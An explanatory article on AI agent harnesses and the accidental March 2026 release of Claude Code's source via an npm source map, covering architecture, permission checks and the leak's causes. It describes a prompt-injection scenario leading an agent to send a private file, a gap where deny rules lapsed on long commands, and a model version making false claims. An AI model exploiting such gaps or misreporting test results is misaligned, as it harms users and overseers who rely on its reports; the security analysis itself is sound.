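# Leaked and exposed agent harness code at frontier AI labs

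## What an agent harness is and why its code can be sensitive

An agent harness is the software around a language model that lets the model act. A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. It cannot open a file, run a program or recall yesterday's conversation. The harness makes these things possible by giving the model a task and a list of available actions, carrying out the actions the model picks, and feeding the results back. Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, is a well-known example. Anthropic writes in its glossary that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

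In 2026, harness code and the internal systems that hold it became a security problem. Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code in March. Poisoned software packages reached developers at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Software for testing models also failed over the summer. This code is separate from a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. There is no public evidence that the 2026 code leaks exposed any lab's weights.

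### Harnesses that act and harnesses that test

The word "harness" comes from horse tack by way of software testing, where a test harness is the set of scripts that runs a piece of code under controlled conditions. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, sets four conditions for an agent harness. It must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation, give the model tools that can change something outside the model, choose what the model sees according to the task, and have at least one control that works whether or not the model cooperates. A cap on the number of tool calls meets the last condition, unlike a sentence in the prompt asking the model to behave.

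*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) starts from Macedo's definition but applies it more loosely, counting everything except the model as harness. It examines the source code of eleven harnesses, most of them for programming. The smallest, a research program called mini-SWE-agent, accumulates conversation history without selecting what to keep, so it would not qualify under a strict reading of Macedo's definition. The looser definition is more useful for discussing leaks, because a leak exposes whatever the repository held, essential or not. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* reserves the near-synonym "scaffold" for the layer that shapes the model's behaviour, such as its instructions and tool descriptions, but notes that products like Claude Code use "harness" for the whole thing.

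An evaluation harness wraps a model or a complete agent to test it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes it as the infrastructure that provides instructions and tools, runs many tasks at once, records every step, grades the outputs and adds up the results. The part that grades is called the scorer, or grader. For a programming task, the scorer usually runs a suite of tests. For an agent that books flights, it checks the database for a reservation instead of relying on the agent's statement that it booked the flight.

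Macedo distinguishes agent harnesses from evaluation harnesses by their loops. An agent harness runs an inner loop, in which each step depends on the result of the previous one. An evaluation harness runs an outer loop over a list of tasks and collects the scores. The agent harness often runs inside the evaluation harness, so a score measures the model and its agent harness together, and a fault in either harness can make that score unreliable.

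### One request through the seven subsystems

Barbaste and colleagues divide a harness into seven subsystems. The table gives the simplest and most elaborate version of each that they found. Codex is OpenAI's harness; OpenHands, Hermes, Aider and mini-SWE-agent are open-source projects.

| Subsystem | Job | Simplest version | Most elaborate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Alternates model calls with actions, decides when to stop | mini-SWE-agent: a plain loop | OpenHands: a saved event log that can replay and branch |
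| Model integration | Builds the prompt, talks to the model's provider | mini-SWE-agent: one template, one call | Hermes: five kinds of connection, 29 provider profiles |
| Tools | Define and carry out actions | mini-SWE-agent: the command line only | Claude Code: 43 tools, many loaded on demand |
| Memory and context | Ration what the model sees, keep notes between sessions | mini-SWE-agent: the full history, untrimmed | Codex: an agent that maintains the notes |
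| Permissions | Decide what runs, what needs approval, what to block | mini-SWE-agent: cost and step limits | Codex: written rules, a reviewing model and a sandbox |
| Orchestration | Starts and coordinates further agents | Aider: none | Claude Code: agents that start agents |
| Extensions | Let users add capabilities | mini-SWE-agent: interchangeable Python parts | Codex: plugins from a marketplace |

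Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* breaks a request much like "fix this failing test" into six steps: Claude Code runs the tests, reads the error output, searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits them, and runs the tests again.

Before any of this happens, the model integration builds a prompt, of which the user's four-word request is only a small part. Barbaste and colleagues worked from a copy of the Claude Code source from March 2026, in which the system prompt, the standing instructions that go before the user's words, has a dozen or more named sections. The sections that never change come first, so that the provider can store and reuse them at lower cost. The memory subsystem adds the project's own instructions, which the programmer keeps in a file called CLAUDE.md, and notes saved from earlier sessions.

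The model answers with a request to run the test suite. At this point the request is only text. The permission subsystem checks it against the user's rules and applies the first match, starting with rules that deny an action, then those that require asking the user, then those that allow it. If no rule matches, then depending on the mode, either the programmer must approve the command or a separate model reviews it and blocks it if it looks risky. Codex backs these checks with a sandbox, enforced by the operating system, that limits which files and network connections a command can reach, regardless of any model's output.

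Once the command clears, the tool subsystem runs it and captures the error message. The loop returns the message to the model, which then outputs a search request. Claude Code runs searches and file reads in parallel because they change nothing, but it runs edits and shell commands one at a time. The edit replaces one exact stretch of text with another and fails unless the original text occurs exactly once in the file. When the text does not match, Google's harness, Gemini CLI, can instead call a model to repair the mismatch.

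In a large codebase, searching alone may fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Orchestration helps by having the harness start a subagent, with its own context window, to do the reading and return only a summary. Extensions connect to the harness at fixed points. For instance, a hook is a user-defined command that runs automatically, such as after every edit, and the Model Context Protocol, an open standard, connects the agent to outside services such as a company's database. If the conversation still grows too long, the memory subsystem replaces it with a summary, which can omit detailed instructions from early on.

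The loop ends when the model stops calling tools, whether or not the test now passes. Some harnesses add checks. Hermes rejects a final answer if the agent has changed code without producing fresh evidence that it works, and Gemini CLI aborts after five identical tool calls in a row.

The core of an agent harness is small. Mini-SWE-agent fits every subsystem into roughly 100 lines, while Codex has about 1.1 million. Barbaste and colleagues found that most of the extra code is for safety, user experience, extensibility and the various programs people use to reach the agent. The loop itself is common knowledge, so a leak of a commercial harness mainly shows how a company has built its product around that loop.

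### Harnesses that their makers publish

Several of Anthropic's rivals publish this code. Mullen and Salva (2025), in *Gemini CLI*, announced Google's harness under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone read, change and reuse the code. They cited security as a benefit, since developers can inspect the code to check what it does. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* refers readers to the public repository of Codex CLI, the command-line version of Codex, where discussion threads record many of the design decisions. The French company Mistral also released its harness, Vibe, under Apache 2.0. The programmer Simon Willison looked through it on the day it came out and found the crucial prompts in readable text files (Willison, 2025, *mistralai/mistral-vibe*). His note lists Claude Code as closed source.

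Companies choose how much of a harness to keep secret, and they sometimes change their minds. Google announced in *An important update* (2026) that Gemini CLI would stop serving most individual users on June 18. Its replacement, Antigravity CLI, belongs to a platform with a "server-side harness", meaning that part of the harness runs on Google's machines. The part that users install is a compiled program with no published source, according to Barbaste and colleagues. A harness can also be partly open. The Codex program is public, but since mid-2026 it has fetched its current prompts from OpenAI's servers, with a bundled copy as a fallback, so OpenAI can change the agent's instructions without releasing new code.

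Three large developers published their harnesses on purpose, which is good evidence that the general design of a harness is not dangerous to know. It is weaker evidence about the risk of an accidental release, because a company that plans to publish can first remove anything from the repository that should not be public.

### How code travels from a lab to its users

Code passes through several systems before a company releases it, and it can leak or be altered at each one. Many large companies keep most of their code in a single repository, called a monorepo, so permission to read it may cover unrelated products. Employees often get in through single sign-on, which gives them access to many internal services with one login. A build pipeline turns source code into a finished release through a series of automated steps, which typically include compressing, testing and packaging the code. The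 company may then sign the release with a code-signing certificate, which ties the signature to a named publisher and lets an operating system check who made the program and whether anyone has altered it since.

The release often goes to a package registry, a public service where developers download software components. Examples include npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Mistral distributes Vibe through PyPI. At every stage, people and machines access systems with credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens. Anyone with a copy of a working credential generally has the same access as its owner.

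### What else the code holds, and what can go wrong

A lab's tooling contains prompts and traces of work in progress as well as program logic. In the Claude Code source, Barbaste and colleagues found experimental numerical limits on answer length that applied only to Anthropic's internal builds, while the builds for outside users had a general instruction to be brief. Codex includes a file that lists models by name with their instructions, which could reveal an unannounced product. Configuration files and logs may hold the addresses of internal servers or, through carelessness, live credentials.

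An evaluation repository can also be sensitive because it holds the tasks, the scorers, and often the answers. Anthropic advises writing a reference solution for every task, a known working output that passes all the graders, to prove that the task is solvable and the scorer works. This is sound practice, but it also produces an answer key. Transcripts of past runs can be just as revealing, since they record every tool call and its result.

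An outsider can use such material to learn something, alter something, or gain access to something else. These uses differ in how far the damage spreads and in what a company can do about it afterwards.

Learning from exposed code is usually the least harmful outcome, but nobody can reverse it. A competitor may pick up ideas from a prompt, and an attacker may look for gaps in the permission rules. An exposed answer key causes a different kind of harm, because a model that has seen the answers can score well without the ability the test is supposed to measure.

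An attacker who alters code can reach more people through a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with a component that others already trust and will install themselves. Agent harnesses are attractive for this kind of attack because, as *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) explains, a harness can open a command line, rewrite files and connect to the network, all under the identity of the person running it. A tampered harness has the same access. A tampered scorer does less noticeable damage by passing work that should fail.

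A modest breach becomes serious when it gives attackers further access. Hegelich and colleagues recount the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. The attackers began with one developer's machine, used an internal AI tool to compromise two more engineers, and obtained a token that let them deploy software, through which they reached the service that authorises payments. In such cases the company can at least cancel the stolen credentials if it notices in time. One harm can also lead to another. For example, a token found in a leaked file may give access to a registry account, which can then be used to publish an altered release.

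Cryptographers have long asked whether a leak of code alone should endanger anyone. In 1883 the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble, so that only the key needs protecting. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the idea to computers. Their principle of open design holds that a protection mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance of how it works. They also argued that it is unrealistic to expect any widely distributed system to stay secret, which applies to an agent harness installed on many developers' laptops.

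The same 1975 paper includes the principles that every program should run with the fewest privileges it needs and that the default should be no access. Hegelich and colleagues argue that coding agents routinely reverse this, because once installed they inherit access to the user's files, credentials and network connections. An agent with this access is vulnerable whether or not its source code is public.

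Open design applies to the mechanisms that protect a system. It is not a reason to publish product plans or the answers to a test. An answer key is more like a password, because it is useful only while the party being tested does not have it.

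## How the Claude Code source was published by mistake in March 2026

Anthropic distributes Claude Code partly through the npm registry. On 30 March 2026 it uploaded version 2.1.88 with a debugging file that should have stayed inside the company. Anyone could recover the program's readable source code from that file, without breaking into Anthropic's systems.

### From source code to npm package

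Claude Code is written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript that records what kind of data each variable holds. Before a release, a program called a bundler joins the source files into a single JavaScript file. Anthropic uses Bun, a set of JavaScript tools that it bought in December 2025, as Willison noted at the time. The build also compresses the code by removing comments and line breaks and shortening names. The finished file, `cli.js`, works like the original but is very hard to read.

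Compression makes debugging harder for Anthropic's own developers too, because an error report may point to the fifty-thousandth character of a single line. A source map solves this problem by linking positions in the compressed code to the file, line and column they came from. Generating this file during the build is normal practice, but users do not need it to run the program.

The npm command-line tool then packs the project's files into an archive and uploads it. Developers control what goes in with a list of files to include, kept in `package.json`, or a list of files to leave out, kept in `.npmignore`. If a project has only a list of files to leave out, a new kind of file goes into the package unless somebody remembers to exclude it. *VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026) describes how such lists fall out of date as a project grows.

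A Claude Code package normally contains few files. *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* (2026), which examined the package and the registry's records on 5 April, found that version 2.1.92 contained `cli.js` (about 13.2 MB), a handful of small text files and some helper programs, but no visible source map. Version 2.1.88 had shipped with a 59.8 MB source map, more than four times the size of `cli.js` in version 2.1.92.

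### How a source map restores the original

Suppose a programmer writes this small file, `retry.ts`:

```ts
// TODO: raise this when the new model ships
const maxRetries = 3;

export function canRetry(failures: number): boolean {
  return failures < maxRetries;
}
```

A bundler might compress it to a single line:

```js
export function canRetry(e){return e<3}
```

Both versions do the same thing when they run. The compressed one has lost the comment and the names `maxRetries` and `failures`, and no tool can work them out from what remains. The source map can supply all of them:

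```json
{
  "version": 3,
  "sources": ["retry.ts"],
  "sourcesContent": ["// TODO: raise this when the new model ships\nconst maxRetries = 3;\n\nexport function canRetry(failures: number): boolean {\n  return failures < maxRetries;\n}\n"],
  "mappings": "..."
}
```

The `mappings` field, shortened here, lists the matching positions in a compact notation. The `sourcesContent` field holds the complete text of the original file, with `\n` standing for each line break. A short script can restore the original files, even 1,900 of them, without decoding or guesswork by saving each text in `sourcesContent` under the matching name in `sources`. The restored files include comments, so a map can reveal plans that the running program would never display, like the new model in this example.

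Xie treats a map that contains only positions as a minor leak, and one with the optional `sourcesContent` field filled in as complete disclosure of the source. Penligent's *Claude Code Source Map Leak, What Was Exposed and What It Means* explains that a map can also point to source files stored elsewhere. A reader must then download those files separately, which is possible only if the storage is public.

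A source map covers only the code that went into the bundle, so posts claiming that Anthropic had leaked "all internal code" were wrong, as *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* argues. The package contained one build of one product, not the company's repositories with their change history, tests and unrelated projects. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the package did not include the model's weights either.

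### Nearly ten hours before anyone raised the alarm

Reports disagree about when the package was uploaded. VentureBeat (2026) wrote on 31 March that it had gone live "earlier this morning", and so did Ars Technica, in a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked the Entire Claude Code CLI Source Code* (2026). But the registry recorded the upload at 22:36 UTC on 30 March, mid-afternoon in San Francisco. Anthropic's changelog and release page also date the version to 30 March, according to Penligent. The registry's timestamp is much better evidence than a news report written the next day, so 30 March is the right date, although it was already 31 March in much of Europe and Asia.

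Chaofan Shou, a security researcher and intern at the blockchain company Solayer Labs, announced the discovery on X by 4:23 am Eastern time (08:23 UTC) on 31 March. By then the map had been public for nearly ten hours, and it is not known whether anyone else found it during that time.

Shou's post linked to an archive of the code, which contained about 1,900 TypeScript files and 512,000 lines. Within hours, developers had copied the archive to public GitHub repositories, and thousands of people were going through it. Their findings included unreleased features.

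### Inside the map or in linked storage?

Accounts also differ on where the readable source was. Xie writes that the map's `sourcesContent` field held all of it. The developer Alex Kim, who examined the code on the day of the leak, also writes in *The Claude Code Source Leak* that the map contained the full, readable source. But Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that the map pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's own cloud storage, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* identifies as a Cloudflare storage bucket. Martin's *Claude Code's Source Code Leaks Via npm Source Maps* instead describes the map as a list of files that were each publicly available in the bucket.

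These accounts can be partly reconciled, since a map can contain both the source and a link. The evidence that the source was inside the map is stronger. According to Penligent, several public copies came with a statement that their makers had unpacked them from the map in version 2.1.88. They would not have needed a linked archive to do that.

An archive on Cloudflare storage certainly existed, because posts about the leak gave its address, but it is less clear who put it there. Neither Axios nor InfoQ explains how it established that the storage belonged to Anthropic. Someone who had unpacked the map could have uploaded the result to make it easier to share. Anthropic has since removed the package file from npm, so outsiders can no longer check the original there.

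If the source was only in the map, Anthropic made one mistake, and leaving the map out of the package would have prevented the leak. If Anthropic also kept the source in a public bucket, that was a second mistake. Cloudflare's storage buckets are private by default, so somebody would have had to turn on public access. Leaving out the map would then have hidden the archive's address, but anyone who had the address could still have opened the archive.

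### Anthropic's explanation

In a statement to several news outlets on 31 March, Anthropic acknowledged that a release had included "some internal source code". It called this "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said the incident had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials.

The published analyses don't clearly contradict the part about credentials. Xie writes that the map contained the addresses of internal databases, but gives no source. A database address can include a password, but Xie does not report that any of these did. Thousands of people were reading the code, so someone would probably have found any working key quickly.

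Writing on X, Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, blamed the leak on a manual deployment step and said that such mistakes are the fault of the process, culture or infrastructure and never of an individual, according to ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*. NineTwoThree's *What Claude Code's Leak Revealed About AI Engineering* quotes him as saying that the deployment process had "a few manual steps" and that the team had done one of them incorrectly. Neither account identifies the step. *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* found no public incident report from Anthropic by 5 April, and the changelog entries for the next four versions did not mention a source map.

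Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, told Nolan that the leak looked like the result of someone taking a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic replied that nobody had bypassed them. Paz also said that large companies usually require several checks before releasing code, "like a vault requiring several keys to open", and that Anthropic seemed not to have had such a process.

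Paz was judging from outside, with no visible evidence of a shortcut beyond the leak itself. Anthropic's denial is therefore better informed, even though the company has an interest in the matter. But Paz's second criticism holds even if his first is wrong. If the team botched only one step of its normal procedure, that procedure had no check that could catch a 59.8 MB file that did not belong in the package.

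### Was a bug in Bun to blame?

A more technical explanation spread quickly. NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source* blamed a known bug in Bun, issue 28001 in the project's public tracker. The bug made Bun produce source maps even when a developer had explicitly turned development mode off. On NodeSource's account, this caused Anthropic's build to generate an unwanted source map, and a missing exclusion rule let it into the package. Xie repeats the claim and calls the bug an aggravating factor.

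The bug was real, but it was in a different part of Bun. Besides bundling programs, Bun can act as a web server for sites under development, as its notes for version 1.2.3 describe. In issue 28001, that server was making source maps available to a site's visitors when it should not have. On 11 March, the project's automated account proposed a fix, *fix(html): disable source maps in production mode for HTML bundles* (robobun, 2026), which traced the fault to the code that prepares web pages. Claude Code runs in a terminal, and npm delivers it as a package, so no web page is involved.

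Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, made the same point after the leak. AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026) quotes him as saying that the bug "has nothing to do with claude code" and that Anthropic does not use the affected server to build the program. Sumner has an interest in saying so, since Anthropic owns Bun. The proposed fix is stronger evidence because it came almost three weeks before the leak, when nobody had a reason to play down the bug's reach. The bug almost certainly did not cause the leak.

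InfoQ makes the weaker claim that Bun generates source maps by default. Even if this is true, it explains only why a map existed on the build machine, not why Anthropic shipped it. Xie makes the same distinction, arguing that the map was a legitimate product of the build and that the failure came afterwards, when nobody checked what was in the package.

Xie goes further and blames two specific settings, a line that turned source maps on and a missing entry in `.npmignore`. This is plausible, but Anthropic has not published its build configuration. A permanently missing entry also does not fully explain the leak. The newsletter Coding Beauty compared the two releases and reported that the map was in 2.1.88 but not in 2.1.87. Something therefore changed between them, which fits Cherny's account of a step done wrongly once. The entry may still have been missing all along and done no harm until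 the build produced a map.

Xie also connects the leak to "vibe coding", the practice of letting an AI system write software and accepting the result with little review. Cherny had said in late 2025 that Claude Code wrote all of his contributions to the product. In Xie's view, AI tools are good at adding things to a project but rarely check that something is absent, which safe packaging requires. The argument is reasonable in general but weakly supported here, because there is no public evidence that an AI system wrote the packaging rules, and Cherny described the failed step as manual. He drew nearly the opposite lesson, and his remedy was more automation, with Claude checking the results.

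### The same mistake in 2025

Nolan recounts that Anthropic made this kind of mistake in February 2025, when an early version of Claude Code exposed its original source, including how the tool connected to Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic removed that version and took the public code down. Noqta's *Claude Code Source Map Leak* (2026) reports that two 2025 versions, 0.2.8 and 0.2.28, contained full source maps, and that cached copies remained after those versions were removed. This may be why Axios counts the 2026 leak as the second, while InfoQ calls it "reportedly the third instance" of the error.

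The leak came within a week of another accident, in which Anthropic left close to 3,000 files publicly accessible, including a draft blog post about an unreleased model called Mythos. Fortune reported on the files on 26 March, and an Anthropic spokesperson described the model as a "step change" in capability.

Those files came from a publicly accessible data cache rather than a software package, so they are poor evidence about how Anthropic releases Claude Code. They suggest a broader weakness in keeping unpublished material off public systems. The 2025 exposure is much stronger evidence because it involved the same product and the same type of file, and gave Anthropic a specific warning more than a year in advance. Any changes the company made in response did not reliably stop source maps from reaching npm.

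Frequent releases make a manual safeguard particularly weak. Anthropic's changelog lists new versions on 17, 18, 19, 20, 25 and 26 March, and four more followed 2.1.88 by 4 April. Suppose, for illustration, that a team makes 250 releases a year and gets a particular step wrong once in every 500. The chance of at least one failure in a year is then 1 − (499/500)^250, or about 39 percent. Even a very careful person can eventually make the mistake, which supports Cherny's decision to blame the process. Anthropic has not publicly explained why the step was still manual after 2025.

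An automated check for this error would have been simple. The npm tool can list a package's contents before uploading it, and the build could have stopped when a source map appeared in the list. InfoQ and NodeSource both recommend this kind of inspection.

### Why removal could not recall the code

Anthropic removed the package from npm. Kim wrote on 31 March that it was already gone. By 5 April, a request for the 2.1.88 file returned an error, although the registry still listed the version and its upload time. Anthropic uploaded the next version, 2.1.89, about 25 hours after the faulty one.

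Removing a package from npm stops new downloads from the registry but does not delete the copies people already have. Anyone who had installed version 2.1.88 from npm had the map on their own disk. Other services also keep copies of npm packages. Penligent found that jsDelivr, which redistributes them, still listed version 2.1.88 and its `cli.js` after the leak, though the listing did not obviously include the map.

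*Inside Claude Code* reports that Anthropic removed the package promptly, but that users had already forked the code on GitHub more than 40,000 times. A fork is a copy of a whole repository, which a user can make with a few clicks and others can then copy again. Anthropic then sent takedown notices, while some developers began rewriting the program in other programming languages.

Some of the leaked material was already accessible. InfoQ points out that every earlier npm release contained the whole program in compressed form, from which a determined reader could extract the prompts. The source map added the original names, comments and file structure, which made the code much quicker to understand. Anthropic removed the map from later releases, but version 2.1.92 still included the compressed program, `cli.js`. On 17 April, with version 2.1.113, Anthropic switched the command-line tool to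 a native binary, a compiled program that is harder to read than compressed JavaScript. Anthropic was already steering users away from npm installation, so the switch may have had little to do with the leak.

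## What the leaked code showed about how Claude Code works

The source map gave outsiders a readable copy of a leading commercial harness, and two groups of researchers have studied it closely. Liu, Zhao and colleagues traced version 2.1.88 through its source files in *Dive into Claude Code* (2026), and Barbaste and colleagues compared the March code with ten other harnesses. Both groups read the code but did not measure how the program behaves when run, which limits some of their conclusions.

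They agree that the central loop is simple. Liu and colleagues estimate that decision logic makes up only about 1.6 percent of the code.

### A prompt arranged to save money

A model keeps nothing between calls, so Claude Code has to send the instructions, tool descriptions and conversation again each time the loop repeats. Prompt caching reduces the cost of reprocessing that text by letting Anthropic's servers store the processed form of a prompt's opening. The servers can reuse it only up to the first difference in the next prompt, so if one word near the top changes, they have to process everything after it again.

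The code divides the system prompt at a marker. The fixed sections before it cover the agent's identity, general rules, guidance on tasks and tools, and tone. The sections after it, which can change between sessions or turns, include saved notes, details of the user's machine, instructions from connected services, and the user's language. Barbaste and colleagues found that the fixed part contains most of the prompt's tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) and that separate sessions can reuse it.

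Suppose the fixed part has 8,000 tokens, the changing part has 2,000, and a task takes 30 calls. Without caching, the servers process 30 × 10,000 = 300,000 tokens of instructions. If they store the fixed part after the first call, they process 8,000 + 30 × 2,000 = 68,000, plus a little extra work for each reuse. Putting the name of the user's folder in the first line would prevent sessions in different folders from sharing the stored text.

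One comment in the code indicates how closely Anthropic tracks these costs. It describes a January 2026 experiment on the calls that summarise long conversations. With one setting, those calls failed to find a stored prompt 98 percent of the time, which added about 0.76 percent to the cache-building work of the whole "fleet", presumably meaning all users.

Claude Code sends the project instructions in CLAUDE.md as a message in the conversation, not as part of the system prompt. Liu and colleagues point out that the model will probably follow these instructions but may not. A programmer who wants to block file deletion reliably therefore needs a permission rule, which ordinary program code enforces, rather than a line in CLAUDE.md that says "never delete files".

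Claude Code's saved notes are text files that the user can open and edit. When a task might need them, a model scans the files' headers and picks up to five files to load, so Claude Code needs no search index.

### Tools that load on demand

Before a model can use a tool, it needs a description of what the tool does and what inputs it takes. Most tasks use only a few tools, so including every full description in every prompt would be wasteful. At the start, Claude Code therefore loads only a core set of the 43 tools that Barbaste and colleagues counted.

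The model finds the other tools with a search tool. For example, if a user asks for a change to a data-science notebook and the notebook-editing tool is not loaded, the model can search for "notebook", and the harness then supplies the tool's full description. Barbaste and colleagues estimate that this cuts the prompt's tokens by about 40 percent, but it adds a step whenever the model needs a tool outside the core set.

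Liu and colleagues counted up to 54 tools, a different total. Of these, 19 are always present, and the other 35 depend on feature settings, the user's machine, and whether the user works at Anthropic. A pared-down mode offers just three, for running commands, reading files and editing them. Both totals can be right because the source code covers every version of the program that Anthropic could build from it, and the copy on a particular laptop may contain much less.

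### How Claude Code shortens a long conversation

Each file the agent reads and each command it runs adds text to the conversation. Claude Code has five ways of reducing this text, and it tries the ones that need less computation first. It first limits the size of individual tool results, for example by replacing a huge error log with a short reference to it. Then "snip" removes old parts of the conversation, and "microcompact" makes finer cuts, based partly on what the servers still have in their cache. "Context collapse" gives the model a condensed view of the history while the program keeps the full version.

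If the conversation still comes within 13,000 tokens of the usable limit (at 167,000 tokens if the limit is 180,000, for example), "auto-compact" asks a model to summarise it. Claude Code replaces images with markers, groups the messages, requests the summary, and inserts a boundary between the old history and the new start. It then reloads up to five files, totalling at most 50,000 tokens. It probably does this because a summary rarely preserves a file's exact wording, which Claude Code's editing tool needs to make a change.

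*Inside Claude Code* describes three stages instead of five. Some of the disagreement may come from Anthropic's settings, which can turn off snip, context collapse and part of microcompact. Users would have trouble telling how many stages there are by watching the program, because auto-compact leaves a visible summary but context collapse shows them nothing. They may therefore not realise that the model no longer sees an earlier instruction in full.

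### Subagents with fewer tools

The model starts a subagent by calling a tool, just as it does to read a file, and gives the subagent a written assignment. Most subagents cannot see the parent's conversation, so the assignment has to contain everything they need.

Claude Code has up to six built-in types of subagent. One of them, Explore, searches and reads the codebase, and its settings block the tools for writing and editing files. Another kind of subagent, called a fork, starts with a copy of its parent's context. The harness gives a fork its parent's system prompt, character for character, so that the prompt still matches the copy stored on Anthropic's servers.

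Claude Code also has a coordinator mode, in which a lead agent assigns work to other agents, called workers. Workers research the problem, the lead agent combines their findings, and workers then make the changes and test them. Barbaste and colleagues found that workers may use only 16 tools. The tool that starts new agents is not among them, so workers cannot create more workers. But workers can use the command line and change files, which means they can still do serious damage and the permission system has to cover them too.

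A subagent running in the background cannot stop to ask the user a question, so the harness blocks any action that would need the user's approval. A subagent's definition can set its permission mode, but Liu and colleagues found that the parent session's mode takes priority if the user has chosen one of several permissive modes. In such a session, a setting that would make the subagent ask first has no effect.

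### Hooks, a risk model and a question to the user

Barbaste and colleagues describe three layers of permission checks. Hooks come first, and can block or change a tool request that matches a pattern. A separate model may then assess the action's risk. If neither check decides the request, Claude Code prompts the user.

Liu and colleagues count seven layers in the same system because they include further protections, such as an optional sandbox and the written permission rules. Deny rules apply first, so a user who denies all shell commands cannot make an exception for `npm test` with a narrower rule. Claude Code does not restore the permissions granted during a session when a user resumes it, so the user must grant them again.

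The risk model exists largely because people are an unreliable last check. Anthropic found that users approve about 93 percent of permission requests, which Liu and colleagues interpret as approval fatigue. Most requests may well deserve approval, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. But other Anthropic data also suggest that users review less carefully over time, since automatic approval rises from about 20 percent among users with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40 percent by 750 sessions.

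The model that rates risk reads the conversation and the proposed action. It makes a quick first pass and can then reason at more length. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. This check runs only in "auto mode", which the code includes only when Anthropic has turned on a particular setting. The default mode relies mostly on rules and on asking the user.

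Several layers also share the weakness that each check takes time or money. Liu and colleagues cite security researchers who found that Claude Code stopped applying deny rules to each part of very long combined commands. It asked the user one general question instead, because the full check had been freezing the interface. A user's deny rules could therefore fail to protect them from the commands that are hardest to review by eye.

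### Codex CLI adds isolation by the operating system

OpenAI's Codex CLI is a useful comparison because its source is public. The table shows the March version of Claude Code, as both studies describe it, alongside the July version of Codex that Barbaste and colleagues examined.

| Protection | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Deny, ask or allow; deny always wins | Allow, prompt or forbid; rules can contain their own test cases |
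| Hooks | 27 types of event | A similar system with nearly identical event names |
| Reviewing model | Rates risk in auto mode | "Guardian" reviews actions that would need approval, and refuses if it fails to give a valid answer |
| Isolation by the operating system | Optional | Built in for Linux, macOS and Windows |

The main difference is in the last row. Suppose a web page contains hidden text that tricks an agent into trying to send a private file to a stranger. In Claude Code, the hooks, the risk model and the user may each be able to stop the command. If none of them does and the sandbox is off, the command runs with the user's own access to files and the internet. In Codex, a sandbox that blocks network access would stop the file from being sent even if every reviewer had approved the command. Codex also keeps certain subfolders read-only inside folders the agent may change, including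 a project's version history.

Users can loosen these limits. Macedo notes that Codex has permission modes that set how much the agent may do without approval. The two products are also becoming more alike. By July, Codex had adopted Claude Code's names for hook events and a reviewing model of its own. Barbaste and colleagues conclude that the lasting difference is that OpenAI relies on the operating system for its firmest guarantee, while Anthropic relies on several rounds of review.

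Codex's isolation design protects better against a mistaken approval, and it doesn't depend on secrecy. Attackers can already read how its protections work. Claude Code's optional sandbox offers similar protection to people who turn it on.

### Unreleased features and model names

Much of the press coverage was about unannounced Anthropic products. The best known was KAIROS, a version of Claude Code that would keep running in the background. According to Liu and colleagues, the harness would send the model a short prompt at intervals, and the model would either do something useful or go back to sleep. The model would act more independently when the user was away from the terminal and more collaboratively when the user was present. Each wake-up would cost money, and stored prompts expire after five minutes of inactivity, so cost is a factor in how long the model sleeps.

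A related component, autoDream, would merge duplicates and remove contradictions in the agent's saved notes. InfoQ says KAIROS would do this while the user was idle. The code also included Ultraplan, which would hand difficult planning to Anthropic's cloud, and Buddy, an electronic pet. The code's decoy tools and "undercover mode" were safeguards rather than future products.

None of this shows that users had these features. Programmers often keep unfinished work in a product behind a feature flag, a switch that turns a piece of code on or off. *Inside Claude Code* reports that several flags for undisclosed features were set to "false" in the published build. Liu and colleagues say only that they cannot confirm KAIROS was active. Both accounts are consistent with features that Anthropic was still developing. The code contains no launch date, and companies abandon many features at this stage.

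Some flags are harder to interpret because Claude Code checks them through GrowthBook, a service that lets a company turn features on for some users without releasing a new version. The leaked source shows that these flags exist and what they control, but not how they were set for any particular user. Other code, including a set of extra tools, runs only for Anthropic's staff.

The files also contained code names for models. InfoQ matches Capybara to a variant of Claude 4.6 and Fennec to a variant of Opus 4.6, while *Inside Claude Code* lists Numbat as an unreleased model. *Inside Claude Code* also reports that version 8 of Capybara made false or exaggerated claims about 30 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent for an earlier version. It suggests that Anthropic had tuned the newer version to jump to conclusions.

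Two percentages are weak evidence for that without details of what the test involved, why the rate rose, or whether version 8 ever reached customers. They do suggest that Anthropic had measured the problem. Barbaste and colleagues found an instruction, sent first to Anthropic's internal builds, that forbids the agent from saying all tests pass when the output shows failures. It may have been a response to the same problem, although neither source connects the two.

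### How much outsiders already knew

Much of the basic design was public before March. Macedo classified Claude Code as an agent harness using only Anthropic's documentation. The *Claude Code* entry in the AI Agent Index, an MIT catalogue of AI agents, lists the product as closed source but records its access to files and the command line, its layered memory files and its levels of autonomy. Before the leak, vrungta's *Claude Code Architecture (Reverse Engineered)* had also described how the product automatically shortens conversations and uses subagents to save space.

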